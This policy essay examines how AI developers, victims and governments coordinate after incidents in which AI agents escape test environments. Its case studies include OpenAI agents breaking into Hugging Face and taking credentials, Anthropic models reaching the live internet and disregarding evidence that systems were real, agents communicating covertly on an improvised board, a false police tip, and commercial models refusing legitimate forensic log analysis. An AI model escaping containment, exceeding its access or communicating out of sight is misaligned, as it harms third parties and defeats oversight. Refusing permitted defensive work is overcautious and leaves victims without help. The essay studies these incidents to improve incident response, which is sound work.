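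Congress could shield a company from claims over an incident if the company told the victim within hours. But a company that doesn't have to pay for the damage its agents do has less reason to prevent it. A narrower rule could keep the contents of the warning out of court and leave the victim free to prove its losses from its own logs. The victim would still know whom to sue, so the company would still risk something by warning it, though probably less than if the warning could be used as evidence.

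Antitrust law mainly targets agreements between rivals to fix prices or restrict output, but fear of breaking it can also discourage harmless cooperation. Some members of the Conficker group worried about it even though they were cooperating to fight a computer worm. A rule that one member must give another a time, a network address and a password has little to do with prices or output, but requiring every member to stop testing new models for a month after a serious incident is much closer to an agreement to restrict output. A company could also use such a requirement to delay a rival's launch.

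The Act's antitrust exemption is for sharing security information, so it probably would not cover a joint pause. If A and B put the duty to call and the joint pause in one agreement, cautious lawyers might block all of it. The companies could instead adopt the duty to call by themselves and ask a public authority to order or approve any joint pause.

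## Which parts of a standing network AI developers already have

A standing network needs named contacts, triggers, a common vocabulary, someone with authority to convene members, legal protection for those who share information, and joint exercises. By December 2026, frontier developers had some version of most of these. But nearly all the existing arrangements help companies inform governments or share knowledge when no incident is under way. They are much less useful to an engineer at one company who needs to reach another company on the night an AI agent escapes.

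### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 is the closest thing to a network among the developers themselves. It began as a pilot among the Forum's six members. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that they may exchange:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
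| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards |
| Threats | Attempts to gain access to a model, or to manipulate it, without permission | The identity of a likely attacker, or technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously |

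The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and looking for weaknesses in one's own systems. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about a jailbreak, OpenAI can train its next model to resist it, but its sales staff can't show the warning to customers. In the earlier model of the holder's decision, these restrictions reduce what the holder stands to lose by sharing. The Forum also says it built legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

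The Forum calls the first year's results promising. It says shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms and helped produce practical resources against misuse. The Forum is describing its own work, and its brief gives no examples or numbers, so it is hard to tell how much the companies shared or whether any of it was embarrassing to the company that shared it.

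The scope is deliberately narrow, and A's escaped agent does not fit it well. The first category concerns flaws in models, so it does not cover the hole in A's test network. The second concerns attacks on models, but the break-in at B hit an ordinary server. A could report the agent's behaviour as a capability of concern, but that would tell the other members what the model can do, and B needs to know where the agent has been. The permitted use for incident response is also limited to preparing plans and countermeasures in advance. Once an incident is under way, the brief leaves the response mainly to the affected developer.

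The agreement may be more useful for the people it brings together than for its text. The Forum says the narrow scope lets it gather the teams that work on the same technical problems at different companies. If the wildfire research applies here, these people will communicate better in a crisis than strangers would, but the engineer on A's night shift may not be one of them.

### What the US guidance asks for

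The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the environments in which developers test their models. Practice 2, on staff and organisational readiness, comes closest to describing a standing network.

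It recommends that a company create inbound channels, so that outsiders can report control incidents and affected third parties can send information. With such a channel, B's security lead could ask A whether one of its agents had used the stolen password. But she would first have to suspect an agent and guess whose it was. A also needs a way to reach B. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached an Australian government statistics portal, it told the government by emailing a general public inbox. A list of contacts at other developers would not have been enough, because a developer can't know in advance whose systems its agent will enter.

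Practice 2 also recommends drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, but it doesn't recommend that a company include its competitors in them. A could rehearse its call to B many times with a colleague playing B and never discover that nobody answers B's real number.

Another item is for companies to set clear criteria for control incidents and near misses, and to score their severity. But the document lists severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company would use its own scale. Company A might rate the night's events two out of five while Company B rates them four. The nuclear industry's common scale is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

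An item under practice 1 recommends a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. Such a policy is much like a filing in Mengesha's registry, except that no other company has to see it. If company A's policy relied on company B's logs, and B's policy was to wipe the server holding them within two hours, neither company would discover the conflict.

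The reporting practices, 8 to 10, call for a company to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. B is plainly an affected party, so practice 8 gives A a reason to call B. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance also provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Hoefer adds that, under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and reconstruct what the agent did. A's engineer would have helped B more by doing those things than by correcting the proxy setting.

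The guidance is less clear about who should be able to stop a test. According to Johnson, the guidance is that executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. That makes sense for restarting, but waiting for an executive to stop a test at three in the morning could be harmful. Under the same guidance, companies should have mechanisms that rapidly block or terminate an agent's activity, so a company could reasonably let the engineer stop the test and require an executive's approval to restart it.

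### The White House demand

A week before the guidance appeared, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which was set up to decide how the government should handle advanced AI, made a much blunter request. It told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the request a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these companies.

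The task force described disclosure as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Its leaders also warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the leaders discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October.

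The task force assigned one of its members, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, to build a reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, a wider range of events than the control incidents in the guidance. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Gold (2026) first reported the announcement in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force has 120 days to do its work, ending in mid-February 2027.

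"Immediately" could also mean several things. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A rule about prompt disclosure can shorten the time between detection and notification, but not the weeks before detection, and in the invented case A never detects the problem.

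### Who must report, to whom and when

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents, so the firmest duties come from the states and the European Union. The last column of the table shows how each rule would apply to A's agent on B's server, assuming A has worked out what happened.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What counts | Would A have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
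| California, SB 53 | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent dangers, a suitable public-safety authority | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A "critical safety incident" | Almost certainly not |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Essentially the same as in California | Almost certainly not |
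| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | A "serious incident" | Unclear |
| White House demand | Federal officials, through a system that Michael is still building | Immediately | Incidents involving the company's models | Probably, but the legal force is doubtful |

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services collects reports on AI incidents. The office also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, so it knows a good deal about contacts, exercises and mutual aid. But SB 53 does not require it to run the response to an AI incident or to tell one organization that another's agent has been on its server.

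The office will also hear about few incidents, because the law's definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It covers stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control, but only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An incident in which an agent reads a competitor's files but injures nobody will rarely qualify.

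California officials said even the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. Fischer and Presta say that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in California, New York or Illinois, whose 72-hour rule also starts in 2027. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will make little difference if almost nothing triggers them.

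In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack, because the attack caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count. The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It has acted on a report more visibly than any other authority in the table.

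GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, says current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent experts investigate them or that other developers learn from them. It notes that the public heard about the recent cases from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies whose systems the agents entered. This suggests a gap in the reporting rules but doesn't prove one, because regulators may have received confidential reports that never reached the press. The California threshold is better evidence because it shows that a serious breach can fall outside the rules.

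The brief makes seven recommendations. It recommends that reporting duties cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigation of the most serious cases and rules on what data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan fixes for failures, and someone would check that they had made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI also proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.

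More reliable attribution of agents, which GovAI calls for, would probably help B the most. If B could tell from its own records that the intruder was an AI agent, and whose, it could call A without waiting for A to notice anything. The other proposals would mostly give regulators better information. That could make the next incident less likely, but B would still spend the morning looking for a human intruder.

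How California handles the reports it does receive is also unsettled. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect, say the state must ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. They count the sorting of that information among the early choices that will shape the law for years. (Of the people who worked on or advised the report, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and another OpenAI.)

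### Pledges and plans from the autumn

In late September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits. The accord has no legal force, and President Trump has called it "morally binding". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a leader of the White House AI task force, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

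The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Such a body could fairly easily settle a common severity scale or a minimum standard for emergency contacts, but it would find it harder to make its members comply. The nuclear operators' institute also began as an industry body, but it had inspectors, insurers considered its ratings, and a federal regulator could close a plant.

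On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The promise to share alerts is close to what A and B need, but the text sets no deadlines, so it would not have ensured that an alert reached B before B rebuilt its server.

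OpenAI waited a month to tell the government about the Australian breach. It has since apologised for its handling of the breach and now says it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation. A should follow the same principle in calling B, because the call is most useful while the cause is still uncertain.

### What A and B could use today

Set against the parts of a standing network, the arrangements look like this:

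| Part | What exists | What A and B would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | People who know each other through the Forum; the inbound channels that the guidance recommends | A number at B that someone answers at night |
| Triggers | Thresholds for telling governments; each company's own control policy | A condition that obliges A to call B before it knows the cause |
| Common vocabulary | Federal definitions of a control incident and a near miss | A common severity scale, and agreed meanings for working terms such as "contained" |
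| Authority to convene | Federal officials who can put pressure on companies | Somebody whom both companies have agreed to answer at short notice |
| Legal protection | The 2015 information-sharing law, until 11 December; the Forum's legal arrangements | Protection that covers an admission about one's own agent |
| Joint exercises | Two tabletop exercises that CISA led in 2024 | A rehearsal in which one developer's agent enters another's systems |

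Vocabulary has advanced the most. The definition of a control incident is precise enough that two companies applying it to the same event would usually agree. But California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", the EU requires reports of "serious incidents", and the White House has not yet defined what it wants reported. A's lawyers could spend the first morning deciding which of these had occurred. If A had a rule to call B about any unexplained traffic, the engineer could call without having that discussion first.

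The authority to convene is perhaps the least developed part. In August, OpenAI and more than 130 other companies called for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats (Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*), which suggests they did not think they had an adequate one. The government has not settled the matter either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the report from a workshop of more than 400 people, lists clarifying coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

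Outside evaluators that already work with several AI developers could act as go-betweens. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR, to test their models and respond to incidents. An evaluator that works with several developers knows whom to call at each of them, but its confidentiality agreements might stop it from explaining why it is calling unless the companies had given permission beforehand.

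The government is demanding more candour while the main law that protects the sharing of security information is days from expiring. Hoefer notes that a useful incident report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news page whose claim needs confirmation from a better source. Even if the claim is right, a limit on regulatory liability would not stop B from suing A.

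The criminal risk may be smaller than companies fear. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer-crime law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. So A's lawyers would worry mostly about civil claims and customers. A contract between A and B could bar B from using an early warning in court, even if Congress never passes such a rule.

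Rival developers have taken part in at least one joint exercise. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 AI specialists from governments and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, for a four-hour tabletop exercise about a cybersecurity incident in a system that used AI. It held another later that year and used both to develop its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a guide to voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. The exercises presumably helped some of the relevant people meet. But they treated the AI system mainly as something to protect, and developers need to practice for incidents like those of 2026, in which the AI system was the intruder. Neither the Forum's brief nor the guidance's advice on drills describes an exercise of that kind between developers.

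### Who is outside

Membership varies a good deal from one arrangement to the next.

| Arrangement | Companies inside | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, Nvidia, Hugging Face, all Chinese developers |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, all Chinese developers |
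| Paris Call | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven others | Google and Meta, and the US and Chinese governments |
| Planned standards body | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Every other developer, so far |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all four rows. If A were Meta and B were xAI, they would have only the accord in common, which commits them to controls and audits but not to calling each other. Hugging Face, the best-known victim of an escaped agent, is outside the developers' main channel for sharing. It helped draft the SAFE proposal, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined that when it was published.

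Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not part of the American arrangements. They could follow the October guidance, which is public, but they are unlikely to send early warnings to the NSA. The EU's rules are the main exception to this separation because they apply to any developer, wherever it is based, that puts a sufficiently powerful model on the European market. The AI Office could therefore in principle receive reports from both American and Chinese developers.

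Bringing these companies into a network of developers would solve only part of the problem, because several of them release models that anyone can download and run. Suppose C, a small firm in Ohio, downloads such a model, builds an agent with it and lets the agent into B's server. The model's developer in China has no logs of what happened and cannot stop the agent. B needs to reach C, which trains no frontier models and would not appear on any of these lists.

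## How coordination worked in the AI incidents of 2026

The best-documented case of one developer's agents harming another company is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The two companies didn't realise that they were investigating the same event until a week after the break-in ended. Hugging Face was outside the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, and the companies seem to have had no other procedure for such a case. The case therefore shows roughly what happens without a standing network or a shared information picture.

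### What each company knew, and when

| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew | What passed between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July | Nothing | Agents had taken over a server in its test environment; it rebuilt the server and restarted the tests | Nothing |
| 13 July | An intruder was in its systems, and it cut the intruder off | Nothing about the break-in | Nothing |
| 16 July | An AI agent system had done it, but not whose, or which model | What Hugging Face had published | Hugging Face's public post |
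| 17 July | No more about the source, as far as is known | A company it used had suffered a break-in that might affect OpenAI's data | OpenAI got in touch as a customer |
| 19 July | As before | Agents were attacking its own research systems | Nothing |
| 20 July | Its evidence included a machine name belonging to OpenAI | Its agents had collected Hugging Face passwords and access keys | The two compared findings and made the match |
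| 21 July | The source of the attack | The same | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explained how the intruder got in and what it reached. The company had fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. But it did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or a freely available one.

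According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to find out whether the break-in had affected its data.

On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and began to stop the test less than six hours after the alert. They saw no connection with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and this routine request led the companies to connect the two incidents. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and one of OpenAI's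 hostnames (the name of a machine on OpenAI's network).

Accounts of these days differ slightly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. Reuters' sources, cited by Fortune (2026), said that OpenAI did not contact Hugging Face until 20 July, after Hugging Face had told the FBI. The sources may have meant the first contact about OpenAI's own part in the attack. METR and Redwood Research independently reviewed the agents' behaviour but did not examine how OpenAI ran its investigation, so the evidence for the dates from 17 to 20 July comes mainly from OpenAI.

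### A shared store of indicators

An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as a network address or a stolen password. Hugging Face had extracted indicators from its logs by 16 July. Suppose Hugging Face and OpenAI had both belonged to a shared store, where members post indicators and software compares them with each member's own records. At best, Hugging Face would have posted OpenAI's hostname by 16 July, and the software would have matched it to OpenAI's records four days before the companies made the match themselves.

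Several things would have had to go right for a shared store to help. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether anyone there recognised it as OpenAI's before 20 July. Its staff, already working around the clock, would have had to post it. OpenAI would then have had to compare it with records from its research systems. On 17 July OpenAI was thinking about its data as a customer of Hugging Face, so a manual search might easily have covered the wrong machines. Automatic comparison would have avoided that mistake, but only if OpenAI had already agreed to connect its test environment to a store that other companies use.

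The storage account would probably have been a weaker clue. OpenAI learned only after its own alert on 19 July that its agents were using the account, so a match on it might have saved a few hours at most.

An exchange with deadlines like SAFE's wouldn't have helped, because Hugging Face would have had four business days from Monday 13 July to file a first report. It could have waited until Friday, the day after it disclosed the incident publicly.

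### A contact with a duty to call

OpenAI reached Hugging Face without trouble on 17 July and again on 20 July, the day it found the credentials. A telephone number and a duty to call once a company knows it is involved would therefore have saved hours at most.

The four-hour rule for companies A and B put the whole duty on A, whose agent did the damage. In July, a duty on the victim would have been more useful, because Hugging Face noticed the break-in six days before OpenAI noticed anything. A rule could require any member that suffers a break-in to call the owner of every machine that appears in its evidence. Hugging Face would then have called OpenAI as soon as it found the hostname and worked out whose it was.

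The conversation of 17 July looks like the best missed opportunity. OpenAI owned the machine, and Hugging Face may already have had the machine's name in a log, but they discussed whether OpenAI's data was safe. A fixed list of questions for such conversations could have included "Have you seen any of our machines or accounts in your evidence?", which would have taken a minute to ask. In Manchester, too, nobody asked the people who were available and could judge the danger in the foyer.

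How much either remedy would have helped depends on when Hugging Face identified the hostname. If it had done so by 16 July, a common store might have produced the match that day, and a well-run conversation the day after. A store requires much more disclosure, and one day is a small gain in return. But OpenAI got in touch on 17 July only because it happened to be a Hugging Face customer. If its agents had broken into a company it had no dealings with, there would have been no conversation in which to ask the question, and a store might have been the only way to make the match before OpenAI's own alert.

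Hugging Face had already cut the agents off, so an earlier match would mostly have told it what had attacked it. OpenAI would probably have gained more, because its agents went on attacking its own research systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. A match on 16 or 17 July might have led OpenAI to stop the test before then. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to want victims to contact them, which the simple model of competitors' incentives leaves out.

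The companies would also have needed a safe way to talk. The agents had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 19 July they also read secrets stored at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An emergency contact list should therefore include a channel that runs on neither company's ordinary systems, although none of this shows that an agent read the responders' messages.

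### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

A shared information store or a standing contact does not help until the source company notices its part in the incident. OpenAI had not yet noticed while the agents were inside Hugging Face, so it had nothing to post and no reason to call. Evidence from Hugging Face could have prompted OpenAI to look, but Hugging Face did not have it until the attack was nearly over.

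OpenAI had received earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the company's own report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents were communicating without permission, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents on a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a server. They took the server offline, told the maker of its software about the flaw the next day, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents had reached the internet again.

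The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. So the problem A and B share also arose within one company, where one team had seen the agents' behaviour and another had seen the damage to the server. Like A's engineer, the responders found a fault, repaired it and carried on, though they investigated much more thoroughly than she did.

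If a fixed trigger had obliged OpenAI to warn others of any unauthorised internet access by an agent, the duty would have begun in late May. OpenAI's investigators later found that on 26 May agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository (a store for files) on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, and it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI knew about it at the time. In hindsight, a warning in May might still have led Hugging Face to think of OpenAI in July. But a trigger this sensitive would probably fire too often, because agents in training do strange things all the time.

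OpenAI now plans to set triggers based on severity, name the teams that must join a response, and specify who may pause a test or isolate a system, which amounts to a standing network among its own departments. The plan also covers telling affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to contact outsiders to someone's judgement.

Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT firm noze's summary of the company's longer report, explains that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority enough or combined them into one picture while it was happening. The intruder spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the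 week.

A common store of information between companies would have had both problems. OpenAI could not have posted what its incident leaders did not know, and Hugging Face would have been slow to post signals its staff had ranked too low.

### When the forensic tools refused

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze much of its record of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading commercial models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

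A prior arrangement might have solved this. OpenAI already ran a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the incident, according to its statement of 21 July and later updates (OpenAI (2026)). A standing network could keep a list of responders that the AI companies have already vetted, and name someone at each company who can lift the restrictions at night. Neither step requires anyone to foresee the kind of attack, so both should still work when an attack is unexpected.

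The refusals may not have harmed Hugging Face's response much, though. It says that AI helped it do in hours what would normally take days, but not how much time it lost before changing models. It also saw an advantage in the substitute model, because the logs contained its own credentials and none of them had to leave its own systems. Sending the logs to a commercial provider might have been unwise anyway, since a victim can't know at that stage whether the provider's own models are behind the attack. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for help on 14 July, for example, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

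Trusted access also carries a risk, because an intruder who steals a security team's account gets a powerful model with fewer restrictions. These agents had been collecting accounts for days. The provider would need a quick way to revoke access as well as grant it.

Hugging Face advises organizations to choose and test a capable model in advance and run it themselves. This requires suitable hardware and people who can use it, but no agreement with anyone else. A hospital or town council would find this harder than Hugging Face, whose business is hosting AI models, so an arrangement with a provider is probably more realistic for them.

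### How other developers learned to look

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July soon led to others. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records in response on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

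On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments were involved. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

On 5 August, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Willison (2026)). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular (Willison (2026), in another post).

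All four developers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, but Anthropic credits OpenAI's public disclosure with prompting its search and doesn't mention the Forum. A private warning may also have circulated, but on the available evidence Anthropic learned the lesson from OpenAI through publicity, within two days. The first news from Hugging Face had also reached OpenAI publicly. It is less clear how Meta and Google found their incidents. Meta's announcement came six days after Anthropic's appeal, which suggests but does not prove that the appeal led to it.

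A store of indicators would not have helped Anthropic here. OpenAI's agents had found a new flaw in the software around them, whereas Anthropic's had an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. As far as is known, the incidents had no machine or account in common. Anthropic needed only a short message saying that a developer's agents could get out without the developer noticing.

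OpenAI could have sent such a message sooner. On 6 July, it reported the flaw to the software's maker, following the security industry's long-standing custom of privately telling whoever can fix a flaw. Developers had no equally familiar route for telling each other that agents had taken over a server to get round their restrictions. If OpenAI had told other developers that day, Anthropic might have started its search more than two weeks earlier. OpenAI did not yet understand how far the agents' behaviour went, but knowing that the takeover had happened could still have helped others.

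Irregular was another possible channel. It worked for at least three of the developers, so once Anthropic had told it about the misconfiguration on 27 July, it could have warned its other clients that afternoon. It is not publicly clear whether it did. A developer could contractually require any testing company it hires to tell all its clients promptly about a fault that lets agents out. A testing company has less to fear from telling its clients than they have from telling each other, and the rule would work even between rivals that refuse to talk.

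An incident becomes public only if somebody chooses to disclose it. OpenAI had little room to stay silent, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in, law enforcement knew about it and the evidence included OpenAI's hostname. Anthropic had more room, because the organisations it reached knew nothing. Under the simple model of competitors' incentives, a company in this position will often keep quiet. Anthropic may have found disclosure less damaging once OpenAI had gone first, expected the facts to come out anyway, or thought it right to tell people. Because it disclosed during a week when the whole industry was watching, its conduct is weak evidence of what companies will do after an incident that attracts little attention.

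Details were also slow to become public. AI executives were publicly asking OpenAI for more information by 24 July (Fortune (2026)), but its full report did not come out until 26 August. Until then, outsiders had to piece together partial accounts. For example, press reports said that the agents had accessed the systems of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Hugging Face then amended its own account to clarify that the agents had entered a program that one of Modal's customers was running there. An agreed meaning for words like "accessed" would have spared Modal some questions from its other customers.

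Anthropic also had to correct its early account. Its first search had missed some records, and in August, while collecting files for METR, staff found a fourth incident from January (Anthropic). The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. In July, it had blamed the incidents mainly on faulty test arrangements and said its models believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed.

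I would not count this against early disclosure. The affected organisations needed the dates and names, and these proved accurate. The mistake was to add an explanation before the analysis could support one. METR's part in the discovery also suggests that outside reviewers are useful for more than checking a company's conclusions, since preparing files for them can reveal things that an internal search missed.

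Another incident came to light through a government tester rather than a developer's search or a victim's complaint. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A network made up only of developers would have left out the institute, which held the evidence.

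### The order that took two models offline

The US government and Anthropic had a different kind of coordination problem. On 12 June, the government forced the company to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Access returned on 30 June, after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman called the episode a "pickup game" because its rules were improvised.

Anthropic disputed the order. According to Hersman, the company said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, which works only on certain kinds of request, rather than a universal one, which works on almost any. It was in effect saying that the government had overreacted to a limited fault. Hersman describes the government's conduct as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, but she was arguing for a new centre to manage such cases, and her article gives the government's reasons much less space than its mistakes.

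In the Hugging Face case, two companies did not know they had anything to discuss. In the June dispute, both sides knew whom to talk to but disagreed about what a fault meant and who should decide how to respond, so a list of contacts would have been useless. A shared information picture might have helped a little, because the two sides could have run the jailbreak together, recorded which requests it worked on, and argued from the same results. Hersman thinks the lack of a shared factual basis was a large part of the trouble.

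The test results would not have determined how dangerous a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn. The parties could have agreed on that threshold in advance, along with who would run the test, how quickly, and whether the model would stay available in the meantime. That agreement might have allowed a partial measure, such as blocking the affected requests for a few days. Instead, the withdrawal lasted 18 days. It presumably also cut off the security teams that Anthropic had given controlled access to Mythos so they could strengthen their defences.

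Such an agreement would restrict the government as well as the company. Officials who suspect a model is dangerous may not want to wait for a joint test, and they may have intelligence they can't show the company. They could keep an emergency power to act first and still agree to a review within, say, three days, so that both sides would at least know how long the uncertainty would last.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

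The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July involved no break-in, but most of the delay again came before Anthropic knew about it. The table separates the time each developer took to learn of an incident from the time it then took to tell those affected.

| Incident | From the event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
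| Hugging Face | About nine days from the start of the break-in | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | About three months or more for the earliest | Three days for the two organisations it could reach |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | At least six months | Some time before it published its account in September |
| Philadelphia tip | About two months or more | Two weeks at most, roughly |

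In each case where both delays are known, the first was much longer than the second. Under a four-hour rule, Anthropic would have told the two organisations on a Friday instead of the following Monday, about three months after the earliest incident. The earlier notice would have been useful, because in one of the incidents the model had taken credentials that might still have worked over the weekend, but it would have shortened a delay of months by only a few days.

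The Australian breach is an exception. OpenAI waited a month after discovering it to tell the government, so a duty to call would have made a real difference.

The Philadelphia police had some of the evidence, the tip itself, long before Anthropic looked for any, but they had no obvious reason to ask an AI company about it. Police forces receive false tips from people every week, and an officer who found this one baseless would probably have closed the file. A log shared among developers would not have helped, because the police would not have taken part in it and would not have thought of the tip as an AI incident.

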